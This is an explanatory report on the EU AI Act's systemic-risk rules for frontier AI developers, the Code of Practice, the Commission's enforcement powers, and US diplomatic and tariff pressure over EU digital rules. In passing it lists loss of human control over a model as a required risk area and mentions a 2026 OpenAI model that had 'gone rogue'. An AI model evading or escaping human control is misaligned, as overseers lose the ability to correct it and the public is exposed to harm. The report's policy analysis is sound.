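# The US–EU Dispute over Europe's Systemic-Risk Rules for Frontier AI Developers

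## What does EU law require of frontier AI developers?

Part of the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), requires developers of the most advanced models to look for large-scale risks and reduce them. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since August 2026 through fines and restrictions on a model's sale. Most of the developers covered by the rules are American. The US government and some of the companies have opposed the rules, and the dispute has extended to trade policy.

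A single article of the Act contains the main duties specific to the most advanced models, and it sets no numerical limits. Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that companies can choose whether to sign. The rules get their force from the Commission's considerable powers to investigate and punish companies.

### Which models fall under the rules

The Act distinguishes a model from a system. As the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the duties discussed here apply to the model underneath it. They fall on the "provider", the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the most capable level, is nearly always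 a provider.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online edition of the Act, defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

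EU law defines *systemic risk* narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. In a Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from others with an equivalent impact. A model that could guide thousands of people through making a pathogen would clearly qualify, while a chatbot that promises one customer the wrong refund would fall far short.

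A model's capabilities are hard to measure, especially before the model is finished, but the computation used to train it is easy to count. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and is classified as a systemic-risk model unless its provider can show otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the one used as a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models.

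The research institute Epoch AI estimates that about 2 × 10^25 operations went into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or about twice the threshold. Its estimate for Grok-3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. Both estimates come from outside the companies. If they were too high by a factor of two or three, GPT-4 could fall below the threshold, but Grok-3 would still be well above it.

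The 10^25 threshold fits awkwardly with the definition it serves. "High-impact" refers to the most advanced models of the day, so its meaning changes as the frontier advances, while the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. A model from 2023 can remain above the threshold long after its capabilities have stopped being remarkable. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, noted that the threshold captured every frontier model of the time. That eases concern about omissions but leaves open how many unremarkable models the threshold will capture as training runs grow.

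A provider whose model exceeds the computing-power threshold may contest the classification, but it has to argue from what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, so a laboratory that gets frontier performance from much less computing power can still be covered. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can amend the threshold itself by secondary legislation. Its overview describes the number as under review, but the text in force since 27 July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect, still has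 10^25.

Article 51 does not mention nationality, but the developers it covers are mostly American. Reaching its compute threshold requires heavy spending on chips and data centres, and mainly American companies have spent enough. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter named models from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. Mistral, the French developer, is the obvious European company to check, and Chinese developers that offer models in the EU face the same test. Whether any of these companies' models meets the threshold depends on the model's training compute, not on the company's reputation or benchmark scores.

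### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also notify the Commission and meet four further duties, set out in full in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) is the best guide to what those duties mean in practice.

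The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour. The state of the art is still young, and signatories of the Code acknowledge in its preamble that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The standard a developer must meet will therefore have changed by the time of its next model.

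*Assessment and mitigation.* The provider must assess and reduce possible EU-level systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks. Samwald and colleagues set out a repeating process for this. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the full process at least once before the model reaches the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training, and it keeps monitoring the model after release.

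The chapter requires every signatory to consider four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must search for other risks too, using sources such as incident databases and information about similar models. They must also write scenarios for each risk they find.

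The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

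This definition refers to incidents involving AI *systems*, which is difficult for the developer of a model because the harm will often occur inside another company's product, where the developer sees little. Samwald and colleagues address the practical side of this problem. The relevant information tends to be scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the developer hears of the incident, so signatories agree to keep records before any incident occurs. They also agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

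The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty matters for safety because someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's monitoring and can try to train the safeguards away.

Article 55 also extends confidentiality, trade secrets included, to whatever the authorities obtain under it.

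### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 alone gives developers little guidance on what counts as "adequate" protection or which tests currently reflect the state of the art. The Code of Practice is the EU's attempt to answer such questions without writing the answers into law. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the safety chapter at the time the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

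Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but not Meta (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

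A company that signs the safety chapter commits to a written Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will assess and address risks. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The company must review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, and the review must cover any times the company failed to follow its own rules. It must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has built so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

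The developer itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, each signatory describes its own acceptance criteria, including a series of risk tiers, and justifies them to the AI Office. It states in general terms what safeguards each tier would require, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in the decision to proceed. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The EU sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no ceiling on expected deaths or damage. CSET reads the rules the same way and adds that developers must define their criteria in advance. This constrains developers, since a company that adopted a more tolerant standard after an alarming test result would leave a trace. Still, two signatories could justify different levels of risk and both comply.

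Signing the Code has legal advantages but does not give a provider immunity. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request). Meeting such a standard would create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code carries less legal weight, and Samwald and colleagues state at the outset that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

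The more immediate gain from signing the Code is in how the Commission treats signatories. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Christoph adds that signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signing could also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets one.

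A company that does not sign the Code has the same four duties. Article 55 requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) emphasises that a provider may use other appropriate methods. But the provider must justify those methods for each duty, and the Commission, which has already endorsed the Code, will probably compare them with it.

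### Where and when the rules apply

Under *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A San Francisco company that offers its model to users in Lisbon is therefore a provider under the Act, just as a Paris company would be. In principle, a company that supplies nothing in the EU has no duties under the Act. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

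The Act is less clear about work done before a model's release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release, yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Samwald and colleagues want developers to assess risks during development as well. The two articles are compatible if the exclusion applies only to models that never reach the EU market, and a company that does release a model there is accountable for how it was developed. This seems the most natural interpretation.

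According to a recital in the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely internally, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The recital treats systemic-risk models more strictly because of the harm they could do. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of a law that help courts interpret it but are not rules themselves, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far the Act covers a very capable model that stays inside the company.

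The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a model released from that day on must meet them from the start. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that the chapter's drafters chose as examples belong to this last group, because they were already on the market when the drafters wrote in the summer of 2025. Orrick reports that the Commission does not insist on retraining or "unlearning" for these older models where that is not feasible, but providers must disclose what information is missing and justify the gap.

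### From a request for information to a fine

Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a graduated sequence, of which the mildest is the request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may require a provider to hand over the documentation it has drawn up and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It is binding but does not imply that the provider has broken the rules. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

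The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes: to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules also mentioned model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. This may be the most sensitive of the Commission's powers for frontier developers, because the weights are what they sell access to.

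Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to add safeguards to a model, restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without any finding that they broke the rules.

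As worded, Article 93 seems to make it easier for the Commission to restrict or recall a model than to order safeguards. Its first item lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation, copyright and representation duties, but not with Article 55. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission has to use the second item, which requires an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. An order to add safeguards therefore seems to need a test of the model first. The third item, on restriction and recall, requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, a condition that applies to all three items. The drafters probably did not want the harshest measure to be the easiest to justify, and a court might well read some evidential requirement into the third item.

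A company can incur a fine at any stage, not only as the last step. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds: infringing the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to comply with a measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine for all four is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

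A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, which is 3% of its turnover. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than €15 million. Turnover includes all of a company's revenue, even revenue unrelated to AI. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.

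A frontier developer that neglects its systemic-risk duties under the AI Act faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover. Press reports often quote a maximum of 7%. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide, the ceiling of 7% or €35 million applies to practices that the Act bans outright under Article 5, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has full power to review the decision and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

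## What has the US government asked the EU to change?

The US government's most specific known requests about the EU's AI rules are in a letter of April 2025, which is not public. US officials objected to a draft of the Code of Practice, sought changes to it and, according to press reports, asked the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act. In speeches and social media posts, President Trump and his senior officials have mostly complained about EU technology law in general or rejected international control of AI. They have seldom asked for anything the Commission could write into a rule.

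### Complaints about EU tech law in early 2025

Three days after his inauguration, Trump answered a question about European regulation from the investor Steve Schwarzman (*Remarks to the World Economic Forum*, 2025). He brought up EU cases against Apple, Google and Facebook and the billions of dollars at stake in them. "These are American companies," he said, and he called the practice "a form of taxation". News reports later applied that phrase to EU tech regulation as a whole, but Trump did not mention AI rules in his answer.

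Vice President JD Vance came closer to the subject at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He opened his *Remarks* (2025) by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. He said other countries were welcome to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

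He was much less accommodating about American companies. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments might be "tightening the screws" on US tech firms, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". His examples were two older EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said the GDPR left smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked EU users. He was warning the EU about how it treats American companies, but did not ask for a particular amendment.

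American companies were meanwhile making more precise complaints. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told a Brussels event that month that the draft Code was "unworkable and infeasible". He added that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the administration understood its experience. The US government sent its letter about two months later. Public reporting does not show that Meta shaped the letter, but the government had had the chance to hear from the industry.

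### The letter of April 2025

The US Mission to the EU, the American diplomatic office to the EU institutions, told the Commission and several European governments in writing that the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) first reported this on 25 April for MLex, a news service that covers regulation.

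A day later, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg report by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, said that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed the Commission received the letter. The White House and the US Mission did not immediately comment. The letter's existence is therefore well established, but its contents are known only through unnamed people and one document that MLex saw.

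One of Bloomberg's sources said that the US officials called the Code excessively burdensome and set out their concerns about it and the AI Act as a whole. They also offered EU officials access to US government technology experts for further clarification. The offer suggests that Washington expected to discuss the text as well as criticize it.

The Mission's most far-reaching reported request was that the EU pause the Act's entire phased implementation unless it addressed the issues the US had raised. *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg version of the same story, attributed this account to a single unnamed person. Four days after the first MLex story, *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) supported the main point, drawing on a detailed commentary that MLex had seen. The article described a démarche, a formal diplomatic representation,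 asking the Commission to pause the Act's implementation or at least fix the flaws in the Code.

These accounts differ slightly. Bloomberg reported that the EU could avoid a pause by addressing American concerns, while MLex reported that the Mission preferred a pause and wanted a better Code at minimum. In both accounts, the Mission was open to an amended Code. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* says the US insisted that the EU withdraw the Code altogether, but it cites Bloomberg, which reported only that the letter opposed adoption "in its current form".

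The commentary that MLex saw asked for five changes:

- more flexibility for developers
- less prescriptive commitments
- closer alignment with the AI Act
- stronger protection of trade secrets
- a clearer account of how the Code relates to EU copyright law

The request about copyright has little to do with systemic risk. The other four fit the safety chapter at least as well as the rest of the Code. Critics at the time argued that the draft went beyond the Act and created new duties. Volpicelli and colleagues mention an executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who thought the drafters had gone too far on third-party testing. Trade secrets are also relevant because signatories must disclose so much to the AI Office.

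None of the five changes the Mission wanted in the Code required changing the duties in Article 55. The letter also concerned a draft, so the Mission's April complaints may not apply to the version companies later signed.

A pause was a much bigger request. The Commission could not have granted it alone, because the law sets the dates when the duties begin, and changing those dates requires the European Parliament and the member states to pass an amending law.

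The Commission kept to its timetable. An AI Office official told Kroet, for the Euronews report *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump*, that the rules were still due before 2 August 2025. The official said the Code had missed its May deadline because of requests to extend the consultation, and that American companies were still "very proactive" in the drafting and had not pulled back since the change of administration. The official had an interest in the Code's success, but the account suggests that American companies kept negotiating over the text while their government was asking for a pause.

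Regnier was blunter at a press briefing on 4 July. He said there would be no grace period or pause and cited the Commission's legal obligation to uphold the deadlines, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He was responding to general speculation about a delay, which by then came from several sources besides Washington. The duties took effect on schedule.

### Washington and international rules on AI

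From the summer of 2025, American officials spoke more about international bodies than about the Code. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the main complaint in the diplomacy section of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The administration supported cooperation between like-minded nations but objected that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations", vague "codes of conduct" at odds with American values, or standards shaped by Chinese companies.

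Those "codes of conduct" are probably not the EU's Code of Practice. The passage is about international efforts and criticizes them as vague, whereas the US Mission had complained that the EU's Code was too prescriptive.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took this position to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he said that the US totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He also criticized the reasons for wanting such control, calling existential risk an "ideological fixation", alongside social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance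 Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI disasters happen, the US may be outside any global agreement on dealing with them.

Kratsios gave the fullest statement of the policy in New Delhi in February 2026, where he repeated, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

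Kratsios accepted the need for some regulation, saying that frameworks that safeguard the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust and that the best way to regulate was by sector and by use. A sector regulator considers what happens when a hospital or a bank uses AI, whereas the EU's Article 55 imposes duties on frontier models because of what they can do, before anyone has settled on a use for them. Kratsios did not mention Article 55, but his preference conflicts with the design of the systemic-risk rules as well as their details.

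Kratsios also said in the speech that AI governance "must be local" and encouraged governments to adopt "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control". This helps the EU's case, because the AI Act fits that description reasonably well, as a law that European institutions made for products on the European market. Kratsios would presumably answer that a local rule can still be a bad one, and he did warn against regulatory regimes that trade the capacity to build for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". But he would then be arguing against making such rules while accepting that Europe is entitled to make them.

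The US has also been willing to sign some international texts. Brookings, another Washington think tank, points out that the US endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, alongside China and the EU, after not signing the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. This is only modest evidence of flexibility, because signing a declaration commits a government to far less than accepting an outside authority does.

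Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, left more room for cooperation. In Brussels in April 2026, he warned that the EU's regulatory regime was pushing American companies away and that Europe was building up a technology lag that would take years to reverse. Two months later, at an Atlantic Council event, he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But according to Nextgov, he also described a conversation about coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided where that conversation should lead.

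### Trump's remarks of September 2026

Trump's own position changed during 2026. In late July, after an OpenAI model had gone rogue, he raised the possibility of further controls on AI development, Semafor reported. By 14 September he was calling the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "hoax" in posts on his social network, Truth Social, which the Journal quotes in *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vance told reporters the same day that frontier companies asking for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

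Trump was mainly replying to American AI executives, some of whom had just called for slower development. NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that he also described AI as a race with China that the US could not afford to lose. The reported posts contain no request to the EU. In them, Trump claimed that Washington already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. So he was not saying that AI companies should be free of government control.

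A limited search of news coverage from August to early October 2026 found no official US comment on the systemic-risk duties themselves, though one may exist. At a summit in early September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the US was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws. Washington argued against the EU's view at the summit, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026).

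The clearest American criticism from those weeks came from outside government, in a paper for the think tank ITIF. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and weaken the US against China. It calls for the EU to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington.

European politicians expect more US opposition once enforcement cases begin. The MEP Michael McNamara told the Swedish news outlet Dagens PS, in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, that the administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. However, the most recent angry reaction from Washington described in that report followed a July fine against Google under a different EU law.

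### Which objections could the EU meet?

American officials have objected to the content of the Code, to the way the EU regulates American companies, and to any international authority over AI. Amending the Code would resolve only the objections to its content. The drafters could loosen a commitment, protect trade secrets better or remove anything that goes beyond the Act, all without changing the law. Amendments could also partly address Helberg's warning in Brussels, since cheaper compliance would give companies less reason to leave. Kratsios's preference for regulation by sector would be much harder to satisfy, because the EU would have to replace Article 55 rather than just explain it better.

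If the US objects to the EU fining and supervising American companies at all, better drafting will not resolve the dispute. An exemption for American developers would remove most of the companies the systemic-risk rules cover. The Commission could enforce the rules gently or rarely without changing the text. Trump's answer at Davos is hard to read as a milder objection. Vance's speech is easier to read that way, because he complained of "onerous" rules rather than all rules, and a government that objects to the burden might accept a lighter one.

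Amending the AI Act would not resolve the US objection to international authority, because the Act does not require the US government to join or obey anything. Kratsios would still reject global governance of AI if the EU repealed Article 55, and the US could accept the Act while still refusing to join an international body. The disagreement continues. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, and that the EU supports a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for a body to monitor AI safety.

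Trump also denied, in his September posts, that the gravest risks exist. Anyone who believes that will see a duty to assess them as pointless, however the EU words it. The April 2025 letter, as reported, contained no such denial, and Helberg's list of "real-world harms" overlaps with the Code's four specified risks on cybersecurity. But Trump dismissed loss of human control, another of the four, and the EU cannot meet that objection by redrafting.

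## How has Washington tied trade to EU digital rules?

Since February 2025 the US government has repeatedly threatened the EU with tariffs over its treatment of American technology companies. It has complained about two EU laws: the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online content. It has also attacked the digital services taxes that several European countries levy on the revenue of big internet companies. None of the threats in the table below mentioned the AI Act, but several were broad enough to cover any large fine on an American technology company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose such a fine on a frontier developer.

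Most of the threats rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), led by Jamieson Greer, to investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

| Date | Instrument | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | White House memorandum | Digital services taxes; foreign fines and regulation in general | Reviews by USTR, but no tariff |
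| 21 August 2025 | EU–US Joint Statement | "Unjustified digital trade barriers" | 15% tariff ceiling for most EU goods; EU promise not to adopt network usage fees |
| 25 August 2025 | Trump post | Digital taxes, digital services laws and digital market rules | Threat of tariffs and export restrictions |
| 5 September 2025 | Trump post | EU antitrust fine on Google | Threat of a Section 301 case |
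| December 2025 | USTR post | EU treatment of American service companies | Threat of fees or restrictions on named European firms |
| 11 March 2026 | Section 301 investigation | Excess manufacturing capacity | 15% tariff on EU goods proposed in November |
| June 2026 | Trump post | New digital services taxes | Threat of a 100% tariff |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump post | DMA fine on Google and earlier penalties | Section 301 investigation announced, but apparently still not open in late November |

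### The memorandum and the Joint Statement

Ten days after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum on "overseas extortion" and unfair fines. It said the US would respond with tariffs when a foreign government imposed a fine, tax or other burden on American companies that was discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property abroad. It told USTR to consider reopening the digital-tax investigations from Trump's first term, and to set up a way for American companies to report foreign rules that harmed them. An accompanying White House fact sheet said the administration would scrutinize the DMA and DSA.

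Neither document singled out the AI Act, but the policy's wording could easily cover it. A fine only has to be "disproportionate" to fall under the policy, so the US would not need to show that the EU treats American companies worse than European ones. The AI Act's maximum fine is a share of a company's worldwide turnover, which an American official could readily call disproportionate.

USTR also lists foreign trade barriers in its annual National Trade Estimate report. An entry records a complaint but imposes nothing, and USTR can investigate a practice whether or not the report lists it. A complaint about the AI Act in the 2025 or 2026 edition would therefore be a much weaker signal than a Section 301 notice.

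Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a political agreement on trade at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and a written Joint Statement followed on 21 August. The US agreed to cap tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, including the ordinary customs duty. Both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". For example, the EU will not adopt or maintain network usage fees, which telecoms operators would charge companies such as Google or Netflix for carrying their traffic. Both sides also promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

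The Commission maintained that its digital laws had not been part of the bargain. The statement gives this reading some support, because it names particular EU laws on which the negotiators wanted concessions (the deforestation regulation, the carbon border charge and the two main laws on corporate sustainability) but does not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act. But it does not define "unjustified", so Washington can say that any EU digital rule it dislikes is a barrier the EU has agreed to address. Later American demands were consistent with this second reading.

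South Korea made a broader promise than the EU did in its own deal with Washington in November 2025. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, a South Korean news report, quotes a commitment that American companies will not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital law, including rules for online platforms. Even so, the same report lists South Korea among the possible targets of a new US investigation into digital rules.

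The Joint Statement is a non-binding political framework, and the EU was slow to implement its side. In May 2026 EU lawmakers were still seeking amendments, including an expiry date. Bloomberg Law's *Greer Warns EU Tweaks Risk Watering Down US Trade Deal* (2026) quoted Greer as saying "We didn't agree to" those changes. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *EU Fails to Finalize US Trade Deal, Risking New Tariffs on Cars* (2026) reported that overnight talks had ended without a conclusion, despite Trump's warning that new tariffs were coming soon. The 15% ceiling was therefore already in doubt for reasons unrelated to technology.

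### Threats after the deal

Trump made his next threat four days after the Joint Statement, in a post that ITIF (2026) quotes. He wrote that digital taxes and digital market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and complained that they gave China's largest technology companies "a complete pass". He threatened countries that kept such measures with substantial additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. The post referred to "digital services legislation" and "digital markets regulations", which closely match the titles of the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, though it did not name the EU. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

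On 5 September, Trump threatened the EU by name with a Section 301 case, just after the Commission had fined Google $3.5 billion for breaching antitrust rules (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). He said the fine took money that would otherwise go to American investment and jobs. The fine came under the EU's general competition rules, which are decades older than the DMA. A large penalty on an American company evidently provoked him, whichever law it came under.

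In Brussels that November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from US tariffs on steel and aluminium to a more "balanced" European approach to digital regulation. This was an unusually explicit offer to lower tariffs in exchange for changes to domestic law, but it concerned digital rules generally and did not specify what the EU should do about frontier AI.

USTR went further in December by naming European companies that might face retaliation. It said in a social media post that US law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The companies included DHL, SAP, Capgemini and the French AI developer Mistral. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* also lists Accenture, Siemens and Spotify, and reports that the administration was preparing a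 Section 301 investigation. The Commission replied that its rules apply fairly to "all companies that operate in the EU", as quoted in CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*.

The listing of Mistral is the closest any of these threats came to frontier AI. It shows that Washington is willing to consider retaliating against a European AI developer in a dispute about technology rules, but not that USTR was objecting to the AI Act, since the other companies on the list work in delivery, business software, advertising and music. The 15% ceiling would not protect Mistral, because it limits tariffs on goods and Mistral sells services.

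Digital taxes have remained a separate dispute. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. That November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed an EU-wide tax on companies with global revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe. The US State Department rejected the idea, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Every member state would have to agree to the tax, and several are reluctant. An AI developer with enough European revenue might have to pay it, but it would not regulate how the developer tests or secures its models.

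### How a Section 301 case works

The investigation into excess manufacturing capacity is the best available guide to what a case about digital rules would involve, even though it does not concern those rules. It has gone through nearly every stage, and the EU is one of its targets.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed during 2025 under an emergency-powers law, as Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026) explains. Greer announced the same day that he would open a series of Section 301 investigations instead. He listed subjects including industrial overcapacity, forced labour, digital services taxes and discrimination against American technology firms, according to Regfollower (2026), a regulatory news service. USTR started with overcapacity and forced labour.

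USTR can open a case itself or in response to a petition from a company or other interested party. When it opens one, it must ask the foreign government for consultations. On 11 March, USTR itself opened a case on excess capacity against 16 economies. USTR (2026) said it would focus on economies that appeared to have excess capacity, for example because they had large trade surpluses or unused factories.

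The public can then comment. USTR took written comments from 17 March to 15 April and held hearings in early May, following the schedule in EY's *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity* (2026). Nearly 140 witnesses testified and USTR received 1,070 comments, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026).

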